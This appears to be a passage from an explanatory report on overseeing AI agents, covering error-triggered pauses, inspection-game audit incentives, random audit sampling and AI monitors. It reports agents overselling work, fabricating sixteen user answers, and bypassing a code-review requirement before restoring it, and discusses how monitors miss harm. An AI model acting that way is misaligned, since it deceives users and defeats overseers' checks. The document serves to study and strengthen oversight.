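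Difficult tasks can also produce clusters of errors without one error causing another. The cause makes little difference to a trigger, since a cluster is a warning either way, but it affects what the overseer does next. Correcting the first error should prevent more if it caused the others, but if the task is too hard, the agent will keep making mistakes. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into a model's earlier steps and its later accuracy fell. The effect disappeared in the versions the researchers tested that reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weaker in current agents.

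None of this shows that errors predict harm. The ODCV-Bench failures were mostly technical faults, such as a command with a missing argument. An agent can also copy a customer database to the wrong place without issuing any malformed commands. A burst of errors is a good reason to look more closely at an agent, but an overseer shouldn't count each error as a likely harmful action.

### A simulated handover

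Yan and colleagues also asked when a person should take over a project and when to hand it back. They studied this only in a simulation, so these results are separate from the measured gains. In the simulation, the AI could work alone at low cost, or a person could direct the work and choose how much to check it, at a higher cost. The simulation assumed that checking reduces errors caused by earlier errors.

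A learning algorithm with a fading memory of past errors chose when to switch control between the AI and a person. On a score that combined project quality, risk and cost, it averaged −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 when the AI kept control throughout. When a person started in control, it averaged −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the person kept control throughout. Adding the same memory to two other learning algorithms didn't improve them.

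In an example run, the chance of a takeover rose after errors. During quiet periods under human control, the person checked less and became more likely to hand the work back. The amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions:

| Setting, with the AI starting in control | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.4% |
| Errors half as contagious | 0.9% |
| Errors 1.5 times as contagious | 73.6% |
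| Human work 25% cheaper | 76.0% |
| Human work 25% dearer | 13.7% |

*Human work* here means its fixed cost. A company that doesn't know how contagious its agent's errors are could therefore use the simulation to support almost any division of labour. The model also assumes that the overseer notices each error immediately, and it is used to choose the probability of a switch, which doesn't guarantee one at any given moment. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

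### When may work resume?

Overseers need a rule for what to do when they can't tell whether an alarm is real. Under OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts, described in August, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out after its monitoring first flags the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a description of its central stop system, says that model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision, so almost all of the possible delay, about an hour, comes before the decision. If an action could do serious harm within that hour, the agent should stop first and wait for the investigation.

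OpenAI has also had to restart work after a much broader pause. Following a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload. Some resumed under the new controls, others needed changes, and a significant number were still waiting in August. By October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

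Checking each workload makes sense because the reason for the pause may apply to only some of them. A single agent's session needs a similar check. If the reviewer finds that the alarm was false, the agent can continue where it stopped. If the agent acted on a false belief, the reviewer should correct it before the agent resumes, since the belief may still be in the agent's context and cause another error.

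It can be hard to find the step where a task went wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites a test of methods for tracing failures in groups of agents. The methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the responsible step only 14.2%. If the reviewer can't find the step, returning to the last state they checked is safer than undoing only the latest action.

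Waiting alone isn't a reason to resume a paused agent. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, a quiet period under human control is informative because the AI still contributes suggestions and can make errors. A fully paused agent does nothing, so a night without incidents is no evidence of how it will behave once resumed.

After a clear false alarm, the overseer can reset the running total to zero, but should also record the harmless explanation, or the same kind of work will soon trigger another stop. If the reviewer found nothing wrong but isn't sure, the agent could resume with the total at 1.5. Three suspicious steps in a row would then stop it again, while fifteen normal steps would bring the total back to zero.

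## When are an agent's incentives reason enough to doubt it?

An agent can work through a task in an ordinary way, fail, and still report "All tests pass, the task is complete". A running total of suspicious steps would stay at zero, because the work looks ordinary and agents that succeed write the same report. The overseer still has reason to check it, because training may have rewarded such reports whether or not they were true.

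An agent can benefit from making several routine claims even when they are false. If nobody checks, an agent that reports a task complete will usually score better than one that reports it half done. An agent that grades its own work has a similar reason to be generous. When an agent explains its own failure, it may be penalized less for blaming a broken tool than for admitting a careless mistake. An admission such as "I deleted the wrong file" is easier to believe because the agent gains nothing by inventing it.

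### What an incentive is for a trained model

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to think about rewards or want anything.

Researchers trained a small model to solve programming problems, giving it one point for code that passed the tests and nothing for any other result, including declining the problem. A wild guess was therefore never worse than declining, and after training, 62% of the model's responses were wrong code. In another run they gave a tenth of a point for declining, and the model declined 97.5% of the problems and solved only 1.5%. This was a poor strategy even under those rewards, because another model from the same project solved 42% of the problems when forced to attempt them all, which would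 have earned about four times as many points as declining. Training can therefore produce behaviour that a person calculating their own advantage would avoid.

An overseer who knows roughly how an agent was trained can ask whether a false version of its claim would have scored as well in training as a true one. If the training software reran the tests, a false "all tests pass" would have scored badly, but a false "I read every file carefully" would probably have scored as well as a true one, so that claim deserves more doubt.

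### Deterrence and verification

Economists have long studied the same problem in people. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using their time in other ways. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, but not necessarily in their basic motives. The authorities can deter them by raising either the chance of conviction or the severity of the punishment. Since enforcement costs money, Becker asks how many offences a society should allow.

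*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which only one party knows the true result unless somebody pays to verify it. Checking every report would be wasteful, so the parties agree in advance when to check. An ordinary loan can work this way, with the lender inspecting the borrower's books only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, because a solvent borrower would gain by making that claim falsely.

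### The inspection game

Becker treats the chance of getting caught as something the authorities choose. But whoever checks also has incentives, and may check less when there is little to find. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a standard *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Let *G* be the agent's gain from misbehaving and *D* the penalty gap, which is the difference between its reward after a good verdict and after a bad one. An unaudited response earns the same reward as a good verdict. If the auditor checks a share *m* of responses, misbehaving changes the agent's average payoff by

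*G* − *mD*.

Let *a* be the share of responses in which the agent behaves well. The auditor earns *R* for a catch, pays *k* for each audit and loses a further *F* if the response turns out to be good, which counts as a false alarm. An audit therefore earns the auditor, on average,

(1 − *a*)*R* − *aF* − *k*,

and not auditing earns nothing.

Suppose *G* = 1, *D* = 20, *R* = 10, *k* = 1 and *F* = 2. If the agent's reward for an unaudited good response counts as zero, the payoffs are:

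| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaves well | Agent 0, auditor −3 | Agent 0, auditor 0 |
| Agent misbehaves | Agent −19, auditor 9 | Agent 1, auditor 0 |

No box in this table is stable. If the agent misbehaves, the auditor does better by checking. If the auditor checks, the agent does better by behaving well. But then the auditor wastes 3 units on every check and does better by stopping. Once the checks stop, the agent does better by misbehaving again.

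The only equilibrium is a *mixed* one, in which both players choose at random and neither can do better by changing the odds. The agent is indifferent when *mD* = *G*, and the auditor is indifferent when an audit earns zero on average, so

*m* = *G*/*D* = 1/20 = 5%

and

*a* = (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *F*) = 9/12 = 75%.

If the penalty gap doubles to 40, the audit rate falls to 2.5%, but the agent still behaves well only 75% of the time. A harsher penalty makes the agent more cautious at first, which leaves the auditor with less to catch. The auditor then checks less often until misbehaving is worthwhile again. The agent's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs, because it has to leave the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing. With the original penalty gap of 20, raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 22 would increase good behaviour to 87.5% and leave the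 audit rate at 5%.

Game theorists call this the *paradox of penalties*. It seems to be only partly true of people. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. Models in training may not settle at the equilibrium either, because they adjust gradually, and Agarwal and colleagues note that such learning can cycle.

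### Why it helps to commit to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the auditor can't cut back on audits. Suppose the overseer announces that software will audit a random 6% of responses, whatever earlier audits have found. Misbehaving then lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.2 (1 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.2), so an agent that responds to the payoffs behaves well every time.

| Per 10,000 responses | Audits | Bad responses | Bad responses caught |
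|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor free to choose | 500 | 2,500 | 125 |
| Overseer committed to 6% | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Commitment is a loss in the auditor's own payoffs, since 600 audits cost 3 units each and catch nothing. The overseer gains because those payoffs leave out the harm from the 2,375 bad responses that get through. Ignoring any rewards the overseer pays for catches, commitment is better if the harm from each uncaught bad response exceeds about a quarter of the cost of an audit.

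The earlier cost rule measures a check's value by the harm it finds, so it undervalues audits that change the agent's behaviour. In this example, audits that find nothing are worth their cost, but they are also the ones a manager will most want to cancel after a few clean months.

Work on human auditing also finds that commitment helps the auditor. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks which patient records its employees open. The hospital does better by committing to an audit strategy and telling employees about it than it would in any equilibrium without commitment. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other player obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. An overseer who uses up a monthly audit budget by the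 20th may therefore lose the deterrent for the rest of the month.

The overseer can keep the commitment credible by letting software choose the audits. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every response that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. The software makes the random choice after the agent and auditor have acted, and hides it from them. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged response, the agent and auditor can both lose reward, so the auditor can't do well by staying silent.

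Combining flags with random checks can also greatly reduce the penalty gap needed to deter an agent. Suppose the auditor flags 80% of bad responses and the judge sees 5% of the unflagged ones. A bad response then has an 81% chance of reaching the judge. If the judge is always right, a penalty gap of 1.3 is enough to outweigh a gain of 1. With 5% random checks alone, the gap would have to exceed 20. This works only if the agent can't predict what the auditor will miss. If it can, it would choose bad responses that the auditor misses, which have only a 5% chance of reaching the judge.

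### Mistaken verdicts

A less accurate judge has to see more responses. If the judge condemns 80% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, misbehaving raises the chance of a penalty in an audit by only 70 percentage points. With a gap of 20, the audit rate has to exceed 1/(0.7 × 20), or 7.1%. With the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches one harmful call in five, the rate has to exceed 25% even if the reviewer never condemns a good one.

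More auditing can do harm, because each extra audit can lead to a false accusation. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study applicants who can either earn a qualification or fake one. In their example, faking costs at least 0.2, earning the qualification costs 0.6, and being caught faking costs a further 2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs as little as 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it costs at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification. The break-even point is 20%. They prove that welfare is highest when auditing is just strong enough to deter faking. Audits beyond that point add false accusations without changing anyone's behaviour.

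They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. The planner's concern seems relevant to AI training, because a false accusation pushes the model away from good behaviour, and a larger penalty pushes it further.

### Which reports should the overseer audit?

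An overseer can audit some reports more often than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study people who claim benefits or credit and may exaggerate to receive more. The authority announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the claimants then respond in whatever way is worst for it. The authority never needs to audit the lowest-paying claim, because nobody gains by making it falsely. Higher-paying claims generally need to be audited more often.

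Suppose an AI agent's training gives it 1 point for reporting "failed", 2 for "partly done" and 3 for "complete", and takes away 10 points for a false report that an audit exposes. An agent that has failed gains 2 points by claiming completion, so to deter this the overseer must audit slightly more than 20% (2/10) of "complete" reports. It must also audit slightly more than 10% of "partly done" reports, but no "failed" reports. If the penalty were 20 points, half as many audits would keep the agent honest. Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never hurts an authority that commits to its audit policy, which is the main difference from the inspection game.

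Sometimes the overseer can't audit enough reports for this. In the same example, if it can audit at most 10% of reports, no policy can rule out the outcome in which every agent claims completion. Das and colleagues then use all the audits on the highest-paying claim. When audits are expensive, their best policy may also allow some exaggeration.

They find no advantage in adjusting audit rates to the reports that come in, as long as penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments. A company could therefore announce a fixed audit schedule. But the result assumes many small claimants, known penalties and audits that always reveal a false claim. A company usually runs many copies of one model, which may all exaggerate in the same way, and its reviewers sometimes miss false claims.

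The overseer also has to know which report benefits the agent. If an agent can end a tedious task by declaring it impossible, it may benefit from reporting failure, as Townsend's borrower does.

### An experiment with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards during training could keep both the agent and the auditor working properly. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The agent solved programming problems or declined them. The auditor read each solution and either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The researchers could score both because they had correct tests for every problem.

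A control program then chose one of eight sets of rewards for each of 80 rounds of training. After each round, it estimated how good the results were on other problems, giving 1 point for a correct solution that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that nobody caught. It used these estimates to choose the next set.

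| Training | Wrong code, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Agent alone, one point for correct code | 62.2% |
| Agent and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Agent and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Agent and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues count any wrong code that the agent submits as a *hallucination*. Their headline result is a 52% reduction in these hallucinations, from 59.8%, the best result from fixed rewards, to 28.6%.

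Part of the reduction came from declining more often. The agent chose sensibly which problems to decline. When forced to attempt them, it failed 86%, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it submitted wrong code for 56.8% of problems, compared with 84.0% for the version with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But it also solved fewer problems than that version, so a company would have to decide how much an avoided error is worth.

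With the fixed detailed rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the agent's improvement, which left the auditor with too little to gain from checking. That fits the inspection game, but it can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the agent's responses on the validation problems were still wrong at the end. The rewards also deducted 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test but nothing for staying silent about a bug, so an auditor that wrote poor tests could have learned to stay silent however many bugs there were.

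Each method had only one main training run, so some of the difference may be luck. The control program's final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were also nearly identical, so it is hard to tell what produced the improvement. The experiment is decent evidence that rewards for the auditor matter, but it doesn't test the formula for the equilibrium.

### Can audits deter an agent that doesn't learn from them?

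In the inspection game, the penalty affects the player who misbehaved. For an AI model in training, the penalty is a change to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most companies that use an agent can't change its weights, so an audit usually has no effect on how the same model behaves later. In the game's terms, *D* is then zero, and no audit rate can deter the agent.

Audits can still influence behaviour indirectly. The developer may use the results to train the next version. An agent that faced audits during training may keep the habits it learned, although it may have learned to behave well only when an audit seems likely. If training has made an agent persistent about finishing tasks, the threat of ending its session might work as a penalty, provided it takes the threat into account. The earlier experiment by Shan and colleagues suggests that a warning alone isn't enough,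 since agents that expected live oversight often still completed the harmful side task if nobody questioned them.

Even without deterrence, the overseer has good reason to doubt the agent, because training has already shaped its reports. The overseer should check a report when the expected harm of accepting it unchecked outweighs the effort of checking. If accepting a false completion report is 50 times as bad as doing a check, checking is worthwhile when more than 2% of the agent's completion reports are false. If 4% are false, the overseer should check them all. The overseer can estimate this rate by checking a random sample of past reports.

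### When the agent gains by asking

Some situations give the agent no reason to mislead anyone. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a cooperative case in which an agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can't intervene if the agent acts, but if the agent asks while the human is overseeing, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down.

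The agent and the human receive the same reward, which falls whenever the agent does something unsafe, asks a question or needs oversight, so any change that benefits the agent also benefits the human. Overman and Bayati also prove that, in some games where the two rewards differ, if acting without asking is better for the agent, it can't be worse for the human.

Overman and Bayati tested this with 144 scenarios in which a user's request leaves out something important, such as which guests should receive access to a smart lock. They separately trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one to play the agent and one to play the human, and left the underlying agent that proposed the actions unchanged. On scenarios kept out of training, the model playing the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% at safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7% of the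 time. The researchers had decided in advance which points were risky and rewarded both models accordingly, so the result shows that models can learn when to ask from a clear signal, but not how real people would respond.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent's and the human's rewards differ. Suppose each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to *κ* at each step, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a future reward by *γ*. A change that benefits the agent can then reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, that is 40 points. In another of the paper's experiments, where an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding lava, a single step into the lava subtracts 50 points.

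The same agent can be in both situations during one task. An overseer might reasonably rely on it to ask which guests should get the door code but still check its report that it sent the code to nobody else.

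## How much can random audits find?

Besides deterring an agent in training, random audits measure how often an agent does harm. Let *r* be the share of actions that are harmful. A randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent choices are all harmless with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

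The company's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, so *r* is 0.001. A reviewer who reads 100 random calls has a 9.5% chance of seeing a harmful one. With 1,000 calls the chance is 63%, and with about 3,000 it reaches 95%. Reading 3,000 calls at thirty seconds each takes 25 hours.

A bigger company wouldn't need a bigger sample. If the agent made a million calls a day and 0.1% were harmful, about 3,000 reviews would still be enough. Financial auditors rely on the same fact. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of public company auditors, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

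### What a clean sample proves

If the reviewer reads *n* calls and finds nothing wrong, the harm rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean reviews, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of calls are harmful, which still allows for almost 10 harmful calls a day.

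Auditors work in the other direction. They first decide what error rate they can tolerate, then choose a sample large enough to rule out anything higher. In one PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control, such as a required approval. If a sample of 60 items contains no departures, the auditor may accept the result. Two departures would be too many, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer about 42% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5%, so finding two is poor evidence that the rate is lower.

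A 5% rate may be tolerable for missing approvals because a payment without one can still be proper. For harmful tool calls, the same rate would mean 500 harmful calls a day, so the company needs a much lower tolerable rate and therefore a much larger sample.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful call in the sample. If they recognise only a share *q* of harmful calls, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ, and the upper limit on the harm rate after a clean sample rises to 3/(*qn*).

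| Harm rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan a search of agents' transcripts for faulty test tasks. They assumed that people would recognise 80% of the faults and AI scanners 50%, so ruling out a 5% fault rate would take about 75 reviews by people or 120 by a scanner.

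Reading more calls doesn't make the reviewer better at recognising harm. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss an error, and calls this *nonsampling risk*. An overseer can estimate *q*, the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful call, by mixing known harmful calls into the reviewer's sample. About 100 are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, although planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

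The 3,000 calls in thirty 100-call sessions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 calls drawn separately, because calls in the same session tend to go right or wrong together. But a reviewer who sees isolated calls will miss harm that builds up over several steps, so it may be better to sample whole sessions and treat each as one item. At 50 minutes a session, ruling out a 5% rate of bad sessions would take about 49 hours of review.

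### Reviewing more of what is dangerous

A purely random sample is mostly calls that could do little damage. Suppose 500 of the company's daily calls delete something or send data outside, and 8 of these are harmful. The other 9,500 are more routine, and 2 of them are harmful. The reviewer has time for 500 calls a day.

If auditors read 400 risky calls and 100 routine ones a day, they will find 6.4 harmful calls on average, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of the same size. But estimating the overall harm rate from 6 harmful calls in 500 would give 1.2%, twelve times the true rate, because risky calls are overrepresented in the sample.

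To correct for this, the overseer weights each reviewed call by the number of calls it represents. Each reviewed risky call represents 500/400 = 1.25 calls, and each reviewed routine one represents 9,500/100 = 95. If the reviewer finds 6 harmful risky calls and no harmful routine ones, the estimate is 7.5 harmful calls that day, or 0.075% of all calls.

About one day in 50, the reviewer will happen to read one of the harmful routine calls. The estimate for that day will jump by 95. These jumps make the estimate correct on average, but they also make any single day's figure unreliable. Reading more of the routine calls steadies the estimate at the cost of fewer finds:

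| How the reviewer spends 500 reviews | Harmful calls found per day | Standard error of the estimated daily total |
|---|---|---|
| Purely at random | 0.5 | 14 |
| 400 risky, 100 routine | 6.4 | 14 |
| 250 risky, 250 routine | 4.1 | 9 |
| 150 risky, 350 routine | 2.5 | 8 |

The true total is 10, so even the steadiest of these estimates is too imprecise to show much about a single day. Averaging it over 30 days reduces its standard error to about 1.5. An overseer should concentrate on the risky calls if the main goal is to find and repair damage, but spend most of the time on routine calls if the goal is to measure the overall rate.

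Instead of two groups, the overseer can give every call its own probability of review, πᵢ, based on a risk score. The estimated harm rate across *N* calls is then

(1/*N*) Σ 1/πᵢ,

where the sum covers the harmful calls that the reviewer found. No πᵢ can be zero, since no weight can make up for a kind of call that nobody ever reads. The PCAOB similarly requires that every item in the sampled population have a chance of selection. It also tells auditors to examine some items individually when they can't justify the risk of leaving them to a sample, such as an item that could exceed the tolerable error by itself. An overseer might treat large payments this way.

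The best split depends on how much harm each group contains, which the overseer doesn't know before the audit. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in monitoring classifiers, where the ideal sampling plan requires knowing the correct labels in advance. The overseer can start with a guess and adjust it as results come in.

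### Finding what the alarms miss

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies check the agents they use internally. Monitor models read the transcripts, and people examine whatever the monitors flag. Their review reveals how many alarms are false, but not how much harm the monitors miss. Somebody has to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate that.

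The earlier monitor flags 8 of 10 harmful calls a day, along with 100 harmless ones. Over 30 days, reviewers confirm that 240 of the flagged calls are harmful. They also read 500 of the 9,892 unflagged calls each day and find 3 harmful ones in the month. Each unflagged call in the sample represents about 20, so the monitor missed about 59 harmful calls. Its estimated miss rate is 59/(240 + 59), or 20%.

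That estimate took 125 hours of reading and is still imprecise, because three finds are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 42%. Without the sample, the company would have no estimate, and a monitor that missed 90% of harmful calls could show the same precision as one that missed none.

Leaving out the weights can also make a monitor look much better than it is. Mohl and colleagues gave their reviewers disproportionately many flagged transcripts because faults were rare. In the reviewed sample, one scanner caught 14 of the 20 tasks with an ambiguous answer format, or 70%. After weighting, its estimated catch rate was 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 51%, because the six misses represented many more transcripts that nobody had read.

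A random sample of the actions that Anthropic's classifier allowed would also include overeager actions that nobody had noticed, which the classifier's 17% miss rate doesn't count. The overseer should hide the monitor's verdict from the reviewers, who might otherwise read unflagged actions less carefully. Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output, which may have influenced the labels used to grade the scanners.

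### Why audits usually come too late

If an overseer audits a random share *f* of an agent's actions, the first harmful action they find will be, on average, the (1/*f*)th. With 1% audits, that is the hundredth harmful action, and the company would wait ten days for it. If the overseer recognises only half of the harmful actions they audit, the wait doubles. A disaster that happens only once has a 1% chance of being audited, and even then the damage is usually done by the time somebody reads it.

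Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how rare serious harm can be. The company's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TechSpot's report. A reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 random runs, or 39% of the total.

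Random audits are much better at finding a common condition that makes rare harm possible, such as the open internet access behind these incidents. If a configuration error like that affected 5% of runs, 59 random reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. The agent might have done nothing wrong in that run, so the reviewer would have to check for internet access as well as harm.

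An audit also can't find anything in records it leaves out. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, but the search missed a set of them. The company discovered these in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Financial auditors face the same problem with unrecorded bills. The PCAOB advises sampling from a source that would include them, such as later payments. For an agent, that source could be the network's connection records, which may show sessions missing from the transcript store.

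### What 8,600 coding sessions contained

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI models to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 real sessions. *Overselling* means the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakened or bypassed a check on its own work without the user's informed permission, even if it told the user afterwards.

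Transluce counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of evasion, an agent couldn't merge its code without an approving review. It removed the requirement, merged the code, and put the requirement back. In a severe case of overselling, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned only blanks. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

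Most of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the others from Transluce's own work.

| Sessions | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The figures that Transluce highlights, 1.8% and 1.9%, therefore apply only to the SWE-chat sessions. Across both sets, the severe rates are each about 1.1%. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced, so the rates may not apply to current agents or other companies.

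These rates are also per session, and SWE-chat sessions average about 59 tool calls. If each session with severe evasion contained one offending call, about one call in 3,100 would be an offending one.

The judge was another model, Claude Opus 5, using detailed written rules. Transluce tried the rules on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set and revised the rules several times. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. This should reduce false accusations, but it can't recover severe cases that the judge missed. Transluce found lies by omission especially hard to detect, because the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that something is missing.

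Transluce doesn't report how often its judges agreed with people, and even a low error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If the judge wrongly called 1% of clean sessions severe, more than half of the 1.8% would be false alarms. The scanners Mohl and colleagues tested caught from 17% to 93% of the faults that people confirmed, depending on the model and the kind of fault. Their task was different, but the range is a good reason not to assume a judge is accurate.

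Transluce's study differs from a random human audit because a model judged every session in the dataset. This eliminates sampling error for those sessions, but the model's mistakes don't average out however many sessions it judges. A human audit has sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and its accuracy also depends on people recognising what they see.

Human reviewers could check the study by reading the roughly 180 severe verdicts from SWE-chat and a random sample of the other sessions. Checking the verdicts is easier than ruling out cases the model missed. If the reviewers read 200 of the other sessions and found no severe cases, up to 1.5% of those sessions could still contain one, which is nearly the share the model found for either behaviour. Reducing that limit to 0.15% would require reading 2,000 sessions without finding a severe case, which would take about 1,700 hours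 at 50 minutes each.

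## How do AI monitors compare with random audits and anomaly detection?

Few companies could spare 1,700 hours to check one set of transcripts, but a model can read every session the same day. The overseer then has to decide what the model should read, how suspicious a session must look before the model raises an alarm, and who responds.

### How a model works as a monitor

An AI monitor is a language model with a set of instructions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, reasons about them, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well as monitors with a variety of simple instructions.

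If the monitor refuses to answer or gives no valid score, the experiment records a 5. In real use, an overseer who looked only at sessions scoring 8 or more would never see those cases. Claude Code is more cautious and treats a refusal by its second-stage classifier as a block.

*Back to Basics* (2026) sets the alarm threshold by deciding in advance what share of harmless sessions, *α*, may raise an alarm. If *q* is the threshold that gives this share, the best monitor is the one that maximises

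*P*(score > *q* | harmful), subject to *P*(score > *q* | harmless) ≤ *α*.

The overseer can find *q* by testing the monitor on known harmless sessions, as with the cut-off for an anomaly detector. But if the monitor gives only whole-number scores, there may be no score that matches *α*. If *α* is 0.4%, while 3% of harmless sessions score 8 or more and 0.1% score 9 or more, the overseer must choose between a cut-off of 8, which raises far more alarms than planned, and a cut-off of 9, which catches less.

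In *Back to Basics*, anything above the threshold goes to a human supervisor. Larger systems filter the alarms first. In April 2026 Anthropic said that when it monitors its staff's use of its own models, a second stage removes 95% of the main monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. Claude Code sends a refusal to the agent first and to the user only after repeated blocks. The user knows whether they wanted a branch deleted, but a researcher who sees many people's sessions can more easily notice an agent repeating a mistake.

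Developers disagree about whether the monitor should read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic include it in their internal monitoring, while *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* removes it. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts, but it can also lead the monitor to accept a bad action. That seems to have happened with Mythos 5, whose actions a monitor flagged far more often when it wasn't shown the reasoning. An overseer with the budget to run the monitor twice could run it with and without the reasoning, then review the sessions where the scores differ most.

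### Should the monitor be weaker than the agent?

A *trusted monitor* is a model that checks a stronger or less trusted agent and that the overseer thinks is unlikely to be working against them. Overseers usually trust older and weaker models more, because these models are less able to carry out a hidden plan and people have studied them for longer. But a weaker model may not understand what the agent is doing. A model as strong as the agent should understand, but it may have the same faults.

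Understanding matters most when good and bad behaviour look similar. An agent may leave strange code because it couldn't make a program work or because it rigged the program to pass its tests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling this kind of cheating from honest failure.

Overseers can help weaker monitors watch stronger agents. *Back to Basics* found that these monitors did better when given hints from formal analysis, which applies exact rules instead of a model's judgement. *Hacking or Just Failing?* describes an experiment in which weaker models could monitor stronger agents if they read the transcript in parts and then combined their findings. In the same experiment, monitors became less reliable when the agent knew it was being watched, and telling the monitor more about the agent's task didn't make up for this.

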